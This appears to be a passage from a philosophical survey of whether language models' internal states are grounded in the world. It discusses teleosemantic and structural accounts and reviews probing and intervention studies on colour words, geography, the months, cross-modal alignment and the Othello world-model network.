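Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training a network is a kind of selection, because it keeps the weights that reduce its errors. They acknowledge that natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training adjusts weights to reduce errors, but they don't think this difference matters. They seem to be right, because teleosemanticists already accept that an animal's states can get functions from learning, which isn't random either.

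What matters more is what training selects for. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from ultimate functions that it may fulfil by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. Their main argument concerns the training that developers do after pretraining. They give a simplified example:

1. Judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, ignoring everything else.
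2. Training makes the model more likely to produce the answers the judges chose.
3. Internal states that carry information about the relevant facts help the model produce accurate answers, so training favours them.
4. These states thereby acquire the function of carrying that information. When they lead to a false answer, they have failed to perform it.

Suppose training compares two answers, one stating that coconuts float in seawater and the other that they sink. Which answer should win depends on whether coconuts float, not on word frequencies. This argument doesn't require the model to be reliable. A heart's function is to pump blood even if it sometimes fails, and a model that makes things up may still have states whose function is to track the facts.

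The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that models are already impressive without this procedure, so it would be odd if something so marginal gave them intentionality. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaning are separate matters. This is a good reply, because a frog's retina represents flies even though frogs can't use language. But their argument covers only the domains where judges emphasised accuracy, a limitation they mention only in a footnote. If nobody compared answers about coconuts, the argument gives no direct reason to think that a model's coconut-related states have the function of tracking coconuts, even if its uranium-related states track uranium.

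### Do raters reward truth, or what seems true?

Raters can only reward answers they believe to be true. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than the world. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers and prefer a popular misconception in 50 of them. A state that tracked the raters' beliefs would help the model win all 1,000 comparisons, while one that tracked the facts would help it win only 950. Cappelen and Dever's example of mislabelled loan applicants raises the same problem.

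Williams, who reaches a conclusion close to Coelho Mollo and Millière's, replies in effect that facts may affect rewards through people. Raters mark down many false answers because they are false, so falsehood is one of the causes of what the model tends to say after training.

Animal training suggests that rewards alone can't settle what an animal's internal states represent. Suppose a handler gives a dog a biscuit whenever it points to a spot where the handler believes there is a truffle. The handler is sometimes wrong, but the dog finds truffles by smell, and it seems clear that its states are about truffles, not the handler's beliefs. Another dog could earn exactly the same rewards by watching the handler's posture, but its states would track what the handler expects.

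So the objection partly depends on what kind of information a model's states pick up. A model might have learned facts about coconuts from its training text, or it might have learned what raters tend to approve of. It could easily have learned some of both. Examining cases where raters are reliably wrong, and the text contains enough evidence to show it, would help distinguish these possibilities.

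### Can predicting text be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone can sometimes give a model's states the function of representing the world. There are far more ways to describe situations than situations to describe. Suppose a body of text expresses 1,000 facts in 100 different ways each. A network could memorise all 100,000 sentences, or learn the 1,000 facts and 100 ways of expressing them. Learning the facts and the ways of expressing them takes much less storage and also helps the network predict sentences it has never seen. So training to predict text pushes a network to represent whatever produced the text.

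Coelho Mollo and Millière think this is most plausible in domains with strict rules. Their main example is a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. The rules and the position on the board determine which moves are legal, so tracking the board is a good way to predict the next move. Ordinary writing has few such rules, and they expect the argument to apply only in limited domains.

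The Othello example may not support grounding in the world, because the list of moves played so far fully determines the position. A sceptic can therefore say that the network represents a complicated property of the transcript. The argument from prediction seems to work best where the world and the text differ least. The two do differ in the coconut case, because people can write false things about coconuts.

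*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that the states of pretrained models represent only statistics about which words occur together. Williams also holds that pretraining stabilises a disposition to produce probable text, because it does not penalise a continuation that is false but likely. But Williams's point is about the task of the whole model. A frog's task is to get food, and its retinal cells help by detecting flies. Similarly, a model whose task is to predict text might contain states whose function is to help it do so by tracking facts.

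Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that selection can happen within a single response, without any change to the weights. If a prompt pairs a few colour names with their red, green and blue values, a model can work out the pattern and apply it to other colours. They propose that this process selects activations that fit the task. This seems to be their weakest suggestion, because the activations last only as long as the conversation and aren't preserved on the basis of past success or failure.

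### Identical models with different histories

If content depends on history, two identical systems can differ in what they represent. Philosophers usually discuss this through Swampman, a perfect duplicate of a person that forms by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random initial weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They accept that its states would be about nothing, because no selection has given them functions. Brief fine-tuning would begin to change this.

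A copy of a trained model on another computer has its weights because training produced them, much as a frog has its retina because of what happened to its ancestors. The copy is therefore not a case of this kind.

Every probe and intervention would give the same results on the trained model and its accidental twin, so on this view evidence about activations can't establish grounding unless we also know how the model came to have them. In practice developers do know this, but some philosophers still dislike a theory on which the past matters so much. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) asks whether activations represent things like grapefruits and governments or only words, and argues for an alternative to functions that derive from causal history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the narrower point that theories based solely on evolutionary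 history will struggle with language models, which did not evolve. Teleosemanticists who count learning as selection avoid that problem.

### Structures that a system exploits

Williams starts from a different theory, in which content comes from a similarity in structure between internal states and things outside the system. A structural correspondence is a mapping *m* from those states to those things that preserves a pattern of relations. If states *x* and *y* are related in a certain way inside the system, then *m*(*x*) and *m*(*y*) are related in a corresponding way outside it.

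The best-known example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite one another. The connections among the cells therefore correspond to the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models of how rats plan routes, the network can find the shortest way to a goal while the rat isn't moving.

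As Newman's objection to Russell implies, structural correspondences are very easy to find. Williams therefore holds that a correspondence grounds content only if the system exploits it, which requires two things:

- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the internal relations. A person's neurons might differ slightly in hue, and the differences might happen to correspond to something outside, but nothing in the brain responds to the hue of a neuron.
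- **Success relevance.** The system's success at its task must depend on how closely the two structures match. Distances among states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances among asteroids in another galaxy, but a closer match would not help the frog catch flies.

This leads to what Williams calls the text-boundedness challenge. Apart from people's feedback, many models take in and produce only text. Their tasks therefore seem to concern text, and it is hard to see how success at them could depend on the models' internal states matching anything else. If researchers find that a model's activations for colour words are arranged like the colours themselves, this may be because people use the names of similar colours in similar contexts. The model may be exploiting a match between its activations and these patterns of word use, and the match with the colours would then be a side effect.

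Williams replies that it depends on the model's task. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people have heard the news. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people will write. Williams follows Shea in holding that a system's history determines its task. Pretraining rewards probable text, so producing it is the task of a model with no further training. Fine-tuning on people's judgements can give a model the task of producing true answers.

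We can know a model's task without knowing which correspondence it exploits. A model whose only task is to predict text might first compute the real capital and then adjust its answer to imitate a writer who is bad at geography. Williams proposes an experiment to find out. People often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although neither city is the capital. Researchers could alter a model's activations to match the real country-capital pairs more closely, and separately to match the word pairs that most often occur together. If the first change improves performance more, that is evidence that the model exploits the correspondence with the real capitals. For a pretrained model, performance should mean assigning high probability to the right tokens, and for one fine-tuned towards accuracy, it should mean giving true answers.

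The closest existing experiment that Williams discusses is by Chen and colleagues, who pushed models' activations away from the values corresponding to a city's real coordinates. This made the models worse at naming the city's country. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers for truth, although the models had only learned to predict text. They also did not compare this effect with the effect of disrupting patterns of word use. Williams concludes that text-boundedness does not in principle prevent a model from representing the world, and that more experiments are needed to find out whether any model does.

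The proposed experiment would be informative, but it would not rule out every text-only explanation. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is a common sentence, so a model could name the right capitals by learning how people answer questions about them. A harder test would use topics on which most writers are wrong. If most books give the wrong date for a shipwreck, but the right one can be worked out from other ships' logs scattered through the training text, a model that outputs the right date has done more than repeat the most common answer.

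Williams's account also relies on history more than it might seem to. The permuted interpretation, on which "coconut" refers to mangoes, matches a model's internal structure exactly as well as the ordinary one, so the degree of match cannot decide between them. The training task might, since raters reward "The coconut is heavier than the mango" because coconuts are heavier than mangoes, not because the pair appears on an arbitrary list.

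### Ancestry without contact

Cojocariu accepts that training is real selection and that a causal chain connects fires to a model's weights, but denies that this grounds the model's states. The world selects the frog's states according to the frog's own needs, and the reward is survival. Training selects a model's states through text, according to the raters' standards, and rewards the model for producing suitable language. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world is derived from the raters.

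Borrowing the standard doesn't seem to be a serious problem. The truffle dog gets its standard from the handler and has no use for truffles, but it can still detect them. The more important difference between the dog and a model is that the dog can smell the truffle. Cojocariu distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling. The frog's cells are coupled to the fly because they stop firing when it goes away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's weights, which don't change when a fire goes out.

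In Cojocariu's main example, people settle on Mars and take a language model with them. For the settlers, "outside" soon means a lethal near-vacuum, and they talk about dust storms instead of rain. The model keeps suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

This shows that the model's states do not track changes in the world, but it is weaker evidence that they are not about the world. If somebody moved a frog to a pond full of pellets, its cells would keep firing at them, and a teleosemanticist would say that the cells misrepresented the pellets as flies. If Poland moved its capital, people who had not heard would have a false belief about Poland. The model's advice about fresh air could be the same kind of mistake. The model on Mars clearly cannot correct itself, but Reynolds distinguishes that ability from having content.

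Cojocariu also argues that a photograph of a cat preserves the structure of the scene and has an excellent causal connection to it, yet nobody would say that it refers to the cat. But many people would say that a photograph is of a particular cat. Cojocariu thinks a model has even less claim to refer, like a computer-generated picture of a cat that never existed. Cojocariu also compares a model to a map drawn from other maps, which is a better comparison, but a copied map can still be right or wrong about the terrain.

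These arguments rest on Cojocariu's view that grounding is something organisms achieve by experiencing the world. If so, a text-trained model obviously lacks it, and, as Cojocariu says, no test in language could distinguish grounding from a sufficiently good command of language. But this view makes experience part of the definition of grounding. Someone who thinks that cells in a retina can represent a fly without experiencing anything has little reason to accept that definition.

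### Unfamiliar contents and uncertain owners

If training gives a model's states content, that content may not correspond to any human concept. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that models' training histories, and what counts as success for them, are very different from ours, and that models may divide up the world differently even though people wrote the training text. For example, a state might track a mixture of being a coconut, being typical of tropical islands and being something raters like to read about, because that mixture happened to be useful in training.

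A probe could easily miss this. Researchers train probes on labels they choose themselves, so a probe for "coconut" might be highly accurate on ordinary examples even if the state it detects has a different content. To find out, they would have to test cases that fall under the human concept but not another candidate, or the reverse, and such cases are hard to find if nobody has a word for the other candidates.

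The post also raises the question of which part of an agent system has the content. It might be the underlying model, a planning module, the temporary state of the whole system, or a loop of tool use that extends over time. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different components may acquire content through different histories. They apply the same reasoning to cameras and robot bodies, which they think add no new grounding unless training selects internal states for their role in using these devices successfully.

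*Intro to the Symposium*, by Sprevak and Fallon, summarises related proposals by other philosophers. Fintan Mallory argues that even within a single language model, we should not identify the bearers of content with just one kind of component, such as neurons or patterns of activation. Shea argues that an agent's representations must be coherent in some sense, and that the agent must have a mechanism for keeping them so. Suppose an AI system's saved notes list a file as present, but its latest tool output reports that the file is gone. If nothing in the system ever reconciled the two, that would count, on Shea's view, against treating the whole system as an agent. The notes and the model's activations might still each represent the file, one correctly and the other incorrectly.

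## Do internal structures mirror the world, or only text about it?

The accounts of Coelho Mollo and Millière and of Williams both require a model's activations to be connected in some way with things such as coconuts and capital cities. Researchers have mostly looked for this connection by comparing the arrangement of activations with the arrangement of things, and they have found matches for colours, directions, places and dates. These matches are hard to interpret because the text-only explanation could also account for them. On that explanation, the activations track patterns in writing, and their arrangement matches the world only because writing does.

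### Colour words

People see orange as closer to red than to green. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models arrange colour words in the same way. They used a survey in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. They located the samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. For each of 18 common colour words, they averaged the positions of the samples people had given that name. They recorded activations for the same words from three models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, including in sentences that differed only in the colour word.

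One of their measures, Kendall's τ, compares how the two spaces rank similarities. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 on the matched sentences, so the two spaces ranked a pair of similarities in the same order roughly 62% of the time. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, no significant correlation remained. Their other measure was how well a linear map could predict a colour's position from the activations. For BERT, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than the same procedure did with shuffled colours.

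But much simpler methods did almost as well. fastText, which assigns each word a single fixed vector based on the words found near it, scored 0.23 on the first measure and 72 points on the second. Counts of the words within three places of each colour word scored 0.17 and 71 points. We would expect this if words for similar colours tend to occur together, as Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest. Abdou and colleagues also found a worse match for colour words that often appear in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", which have little to do with how anything looks. So the models' colour space seems to reflect how colour words are used, and to match the colours themselves where that usage matches them.

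The words may still refer to colours. Abdou and colleagues cite research in which people blind from birth understood strikingly well which colours are similar. They must have learned this largely from language, yet it would be odd to deny that their word "red" refers to red.

### Which way is north?

Someone who learns which way is north can work out which way is south. If they are wrongly told that east is north, they will conclude that west is south. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, used this idea to test OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had learned only from text.

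Patel and Pavlick represented directions with a grid of 0s containing a single 1. A 1 at the right-hand edge might illustrate "east". A prompt gave examples for some of the words, such as "north" and "east", and then a grid for a word it had left out, such as "south". For colours, they used 367 names with their red, green and blue values. A prompt might give mostly reds as examples and then test blues.

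The models might have seen such grids and colour codes on the web. So Patel and Pavlick also rotated the compass and the colour space, which preserved the relations among the words, and scrambled them, which did not. For words like "left" and "right", they swapped the members of each pair. GPT-3 gave the following percentages of correct answers for words that the examples had left out:

| Words | True layout | Rotated or swapped | Scrambled |
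|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

Guessing among the right kind of words would score 16% for the first group and 13% for the compass, and the GPT-2 models did no better. The scoring was also generous, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". Still, GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so it was probably not just recalling layouts from the web.

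The same result illustrates the permutation argument. The relations among compass words fit the grid equally well after a quarter turn, and GPT-3 used whichever orientation the examples gave. It had learned from its training text how north is related to south, but it needed a few examples to determine which direction on the grid was north. Even those examples connected "north" only with a character's position in more text.

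### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from existing Llama-2 and Pythia language models. They entered the names of 39,585 places, such as "Caspian Sea", and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. Then they fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, and tested it on places held out of the fitting. They did the same for places in the United States and in New York City, and for the dates of historical figures' deaths, of songs, films and books, and of news headlines.

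A probe's R² is the share of the variation in the true values that its predictions account for. A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the average has 0. For the largest Llama-2 model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. R² was higher for larger models, and more complicated probes hardly improved it.

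Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that an activation might record only which country a place is in. The probe could then learn each country's average coordinates from the correct answers supplied by researchers, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they fitted probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give 50%. Leaving countries out raised the largest model's error from 7% to 16%. The probes tended to place a missing country correctly relative to other countries but get its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the models had learned positions as well as countries.

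Text can also yield a map of a place that does not exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, who found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. A probe could presumably recover some of that map from a language model too. So an accurate map of Italy in a model's activations is not enough to show that the activations are about Italy. The two maps differ in that Italy, unlike Middle-earth, helped to cause what people wrote about it.

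### How much of the map can word counts recover?

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes the strongest case for the text-only explanation. Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word vectors, which are fixed like fastText's. For names of several words, he averaged the vectors. He also used vectors that another program, Wikipedia2Vec, had learned for individual Wikipedia articles, so two towns with the same name had different vectors. The table compares these on the same 5,984 places, none of which he used to fit the probes. "Order within countries" is the correlation between predicted and true positions after subtracting each country's average.

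| Source of the vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

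The vectors for articles give roughly the same R² as Pythia, although no network processes the names. Guessing the average position of the correct country would give a higher R² than any of them, about 0.96. So a high R² mostly shows that the probe can tell which country a place is in, and people's word choice reveals a good deal about the country. For example, Barenholtz found that the vectors for places farther east were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those for places farther west were closer to the names of American universities.

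He also left out whole continents when fitting the probes, and every method then did worse than guessing the average. This seems a harsh test. A linear probe fitted without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes where it had no examples, so the failure may come from the probe.

Another of his results gives more support to the idea of a map. He subtracted from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear method could predict from a place's country. A new probe fitted to the remainder ordered places within countries better than before, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also subtracted what the static word vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore contains considerable information about position within countries that these vectors don't account for. Barenholtz grants that this information could come from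 richer word associations or from something different in kind, and that his comparisons can't fully separate the two. He also didn't test any larger models.

*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports signals of time and place in the vectors from models' final layers, and describes them as grounded information about the real world. But its method ordered texts chronologically better when it grouped them into longer periods, as it also would if the vectors mainly captured each era's vocabulary.

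### Why the months form a circle

In many language models, the activations for the months lie roughly on a circle, with December next to January. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this shape from word counts. They start from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance:

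PMI(i, j) = ln[P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))].

Suppose 1% of passages mention December, 0.5% mention skiing and 0.02% mention both. If the words were unrelated, only 0.005% would mention both. They appear together four times as often as that, so their PMI is the natural log of 4, or about 1.4. Karkada and colleagues found that the PMI of two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. They prove that simple word-embedding models trained on such counts must then arrange the months in a loop. The same reasoning gives an open curve for years in history, which do not repeat, and a distorted map for American states. The predicted shapes closely match those in real language models.

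A further experiment complicates this apparent support for the text-only explanation. Karkada and colleagues took counts of how often 25,000 words occur together in Wikipedia and deleted the counts for pairs of months. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" vary with the season, and how often a month occurs with them is enough to place it in the year. Number words, which don't vary with the season, did not restore the circle.

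In their mathematical explanation, one hidden variable, the time of year, affects how often many words occur, so the best account of the text includes something other than words. A sceptic can answer that the variable is the time of year a passage is *about*, since a novel set in an imaginary winter would affect the counts in the same way as a weather report. That is true, but novelists put skiing in December because of what real winters are like.

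### Do words occur together because things do?

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* turns this kind of explanation into a theory of grounding, starting from an example of Søgaard's:

1. People who go hiking come across mountains, trails and campsites together.
2. When they describe the hike, they use the words "mountain", "trail" and "camping" together.
3. Training on their descriptions gives these words similar vectors.
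4. So the way things occur together in people's experience causes the arrangement of the vectors.

The paper concludes that a model's outputs are grounded if the right patterns of co-occurrence have the right kind of cause. The second step of its argument is the weakest, because co-occurrence in text reflects what people find worth mentioning as well as what happens. For example, people write about sharks mostly when one has bitten somebody, so "shark" occurs with "attack" far more often than sharks attack anyone.

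The argument also depends mostly on the condition about causes. The paper points out that "dragon" has nearly the same place among English words as its counterpart has among Portuguese words, near the words for serpents and monsters. Pictures of dragons also resemble pictures of serpents, so all these patterns agree even though there are no dragons. The paper replies that not every word in a system has to be about something in the world. That is reasonable, but we cannot tell from co-occurrence which words are. To know that the pattern for "coconut" comes from coconuts and the pattern for "dragon" comes from stories and pictures, we need to know the history of each pattern as well as its structure.

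### Do text and image models converge?

In 2024 Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks trained on different data, including text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In this analogy, sentences and photographs are shadows of the same world, and larger models represent that world more accurately.

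To test for convergence, researchers can take n photographs with captions, run the photographs through an image model and the captions through a language model, and compare which items end up close together. Let Aᵢ be the k captions nearest to caption i, and let Bᵢ be the k photographs nearest to photograph i. The nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k.

Suppose k is 3. The captions nearest to the coconut's might be those for a mango, a pineapple and a palm tree, while the nearest photographs might be of a mango, a pineapple and a cannonball. The overlap for the coconut is then 2/3. If the two models' choices of neighbours were unrelated, the expected score would be k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among a thousand items.

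Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise simply because networks are deeper or wider, which is a serious problem for a hypothesis about what happens as models grow. To correct for this, they compared each score with the scores they got after randomly shuffling which items correspond. Most of the apparent convergence then disappeared on measures that compare two spaces as wholes, but the overlap between nearest neighbours remained. The models increasingly agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret because the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

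The remaining agreement matters because image models have not learned from sentences, so the text-only explanation doesn't account for it. A sceptic would have to add that the same interests shape what people photograph and what they write about. Labels written by people might also pass human categories on to an image model, but *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* reports a study by Luo and colleagues in which image models trained without such labels matched word vectors better than models trained with them. The paper also raises the possibility that the methods for producing vectors impose some of the common structure themselves.

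### Matching words to pictures without examples

If word vectors and image vectors have a similar arrangement, a computer might be able to work out which word goes with which picture without seeing any pairs. Schnaus and colleagues tried this in 2025. Suppose T(i, j) is the similarity of words i and j, and V(i, j) is the similarity of image classes i and j. One way to state the problem is to find the assignment π of classes to words that minimises

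Σᵢⱼ [T(i, j) − V(π(i), π(j))]².

Ten words allow 3,628,800 assignments, few enough for a computer to check them all. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Schnaus and colleagues achieved up to 100% accuracy on a set of ten classes. They also used the method to classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, and got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

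These results count against one form of the claim that structure cannot fix reference. For real words and pictures, most reassignments fit the similarities worse than the correct one does. This supports the philosophers who replied that language is too irregular for its words to be permuted unnoticed. But, like that reply, the method holds the relations fixed, because it assumes that similarity among words corresponds to similarity among pictures. Schnaus and colleagues also supplied a list of ten classes, knowing that each word belonged to one of them. If the list had not included coconuts, the method would have had to match "coconut" with another class.

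*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* applies the same idea to Bender and Koller's octopus. If the octopus had a camera, it could try to line up its pictures with the islanders' words. Once it had matched some of them, it might work out what a coconut looks like without having seen one. This seems plausible, although the camera would give this octopus contact with the world that the original lacked.

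Søgaard had proposed that a system could ground words by learning to map a language model's vectors onto those of an image model. Eichholtz, in *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics*, calls this a dead end and raises three objections:

- The methods for aligning the two spaces introduce "semantic contamination". This is a natural worry if people supply example pairs, since they already know what the words refer to. Matching without pairs largely avoids that problem, though people still choose the classes.
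- A match between two structures is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. This seems right, because a name like "Napoleon" need not resemble anything, and the map of Middle-earth matches no real place. But a match can still be evidence of a connection with the world.
- The vectors cannot have the right history, or answer to the right standards, to represent things. This is the most doubtful of the three, since teleosemanticists argue that training can provide both.

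### When most of the writing is wrong

Where writing is accurate, a structure that tracks the world and one that tracks writing will look the same. Barenholtz therefore recommends testing items whose location or date differs from what their names and associations suggest. For example, Reno is in Nevada, California's eastern neighbour, but it lies farther west than Los Angeles. French Guiana uses the euro and has French laws, but it is in South America. If activations mainly record associations, a probe should place Reno too far east and French Guiana too close to Europe.

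A model could still pass this test by learning what writers say, since plenty of them state where French Guiana is. The example of the imaginary shipwreck that most books misdate avoids this problem, and researchers could use a probe to extend that test from a model's answers to its activations. Suppose 900 documents put a lighthouse on the north coast of an island because they all copied one guidebook, while 100 ships' logs record bearings that make sense only if the lighthouse is on the south coast. Researchers could fit a probe to the model's activations for other lighthouses, then apply it to this one. A result of "north" would suggest that the activations follow what people usually write, while "south" would suggest that they follow whatever best explains all the documents.

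If the model's structure matched the coast when most sentences about the lighthouse did not, the match could not be a by-product of the usual wording. The logs are text too, but they would be serving as evidence, much as they do for a historian. The opposite result would be harder to interpret, because the model might represent both the lighthouse's real position and its reputed one, and researchers would have to probe for each. The test needs the logs because, without them, a person who had read all the documents would also say "north" and be wrong about a real lighthouse.

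Some existing experiments partly test whether models track the world or only what people write about it. Abdou and colleagues found that lopsided usage, as in phrases like "Red Army", can weaken a match with the world, but this is a correlation across 18 words. They also describe a 2020 study by Shwartz and Choi of reporting bias, the tendency of writers to mention some facts much more often than others. Shwartz and Choi hid colour words in Wikipedia sentences and tested how well models could predict them. The models had some success but tended to over-generalise. The correct answer was whatever word Wikipedia's writers had used, so the test could not show whether the models tracked colours or what people write about colours. Karkada and colleagues came closer by altering the word counts themselves, but they only removed evidence about the months and added nothing false.

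Researchers could run the full test on a small model by simulating an island, generating mostly false descriptions of it along with accurate logs, and training the model on both. This could show whether learning to predict text favours the facts behind the documents over their most common wording, though not whether the model refers to anything real, since the island would be simulated.

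## Do models use their internal maps, and do the maps hold together?

If researchers ran the island experiment and a probe correctly placed the lighthouse on the south coast, the model might still answer "north", because later parts of the network may not use the information the probe found. Networks carry a lot of information by accident, since some information about the input survives even random processing. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) entered moves from the board game Othello into an untrained network with random weights. Using the network's activations, their probes still correctly identified what was on about 74% of the squares, compared with 53% for always guessing that a square was empty.

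An intervention can show that a model uses the information in its internal map, but only if the researchers predict a specific change in the output, since almost any damage to a network alters its output. Most of the matches for colours, places and dates lack this kind of evidence. Othello is a good test case because its rules determine how the output should change.

### Training on moves alone

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A transcript lists only the squares the players chose, such as E3. A disc can change colour many times, so a reader has to replay the game to know its current colour.

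Li and colleagues trained a small eight-layer network to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games, which a program had generated by choosing legal moves at random. Each of the 60 playable squares was a token, and the data contained no information about the board, such as that B4 is next to C4. After training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

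Next they trained probes to read the position from the activations. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. On the untrained network, the probes with an extra layer got about 25% wrong, so training the network had made the position much easier to read.

### Editing one square

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the position:

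1. They entered part of a game and chose one square, which might hold a white disc.
2. They adjusted the activation *x* in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there. Each step was *x*′ = *x* − α ∂L/∂*x*, where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and α sets the size of the step. They repeated this in the later layers, which would otherwise have restored the white disc from unedited information.
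3. They worked out the N legal moves on the edited board and compared them with the network's N most probable moves.
4. They counted one error for each illegal move among the predictions and one for each legal move missing from them.

For example, if the legal moves were C3, D6 and F4, and the network's top three were C3, D6 and E3, that would count as two errors, one for omitting F4 and one for including E3. Across 1,000 positions, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, while the unedited network's predictions averaged 2.68 when scored against the same altered boards.

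On another 1,000 positions that could not arise in any legal game, the edited network averaged only 0.06 errors. This is strong evidence that the network uses its internal map. If it had only stored which moves tend to follow others, it would have no basis for getting these positions right, since no transcript leads to them.

The experiment shows that the network computes the position and relies on it. A sceptic can still say that the position is only a complicated property of the transcript, since no one placed a disc in any of the 20 million games.

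### Mine and yours

The earlier linear probes did badly because they classified discs as black or white, while the network represents them relative to the player about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from that player's point of view, and accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A direction in the network's activations that meant black on one turn meant white on the next, so a linear probe could not reliably identify black discs.

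This also made editing simpler. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues just added a vector in the "mine" direction, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Erasing a disc left an average of 0.02. This case illustrates the worry that probes trained on human categories can miss what a state represents. Here the right categories were easy to guess, but they might not be in a model trained on ordinary writing.

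Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the board's layout and that their learned features were very similar. This makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but it isn't evidence that the models use these features.

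### A patchwork of local rules

A person following a game updates the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't do this, because it would need as many layers as there are moves. They also found signs that it does not always work out the board before the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the full position, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game most empty squares are legal, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in late positions, leaving an average of only 0.112 errors, so it seems to use both the board and simpler rules.

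Researchers who examined individual units in 2024 concluded that the network probably computes the board with many independent rules. One unit's rule is roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are "theirs". The rule doesn't carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error.

The network may still have a map. The editing experiments show that it relies on its representation of the board position, however it computes it, and people also play board games partly by rules of thumb. But a map built from local rules might be wrong wherever the rules conflict or none applies, and testing typical games would rarely reveal these errors.

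### From a scene to a word

The Othello network links moves to a board position, while *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines how a network links a scene to a word. The study used transcripts of conversations with young children, which include notes on what was happening, such as a child taking a book from its mother. Each word had two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the network started with no link between "book" in the notes and "book" in speech.

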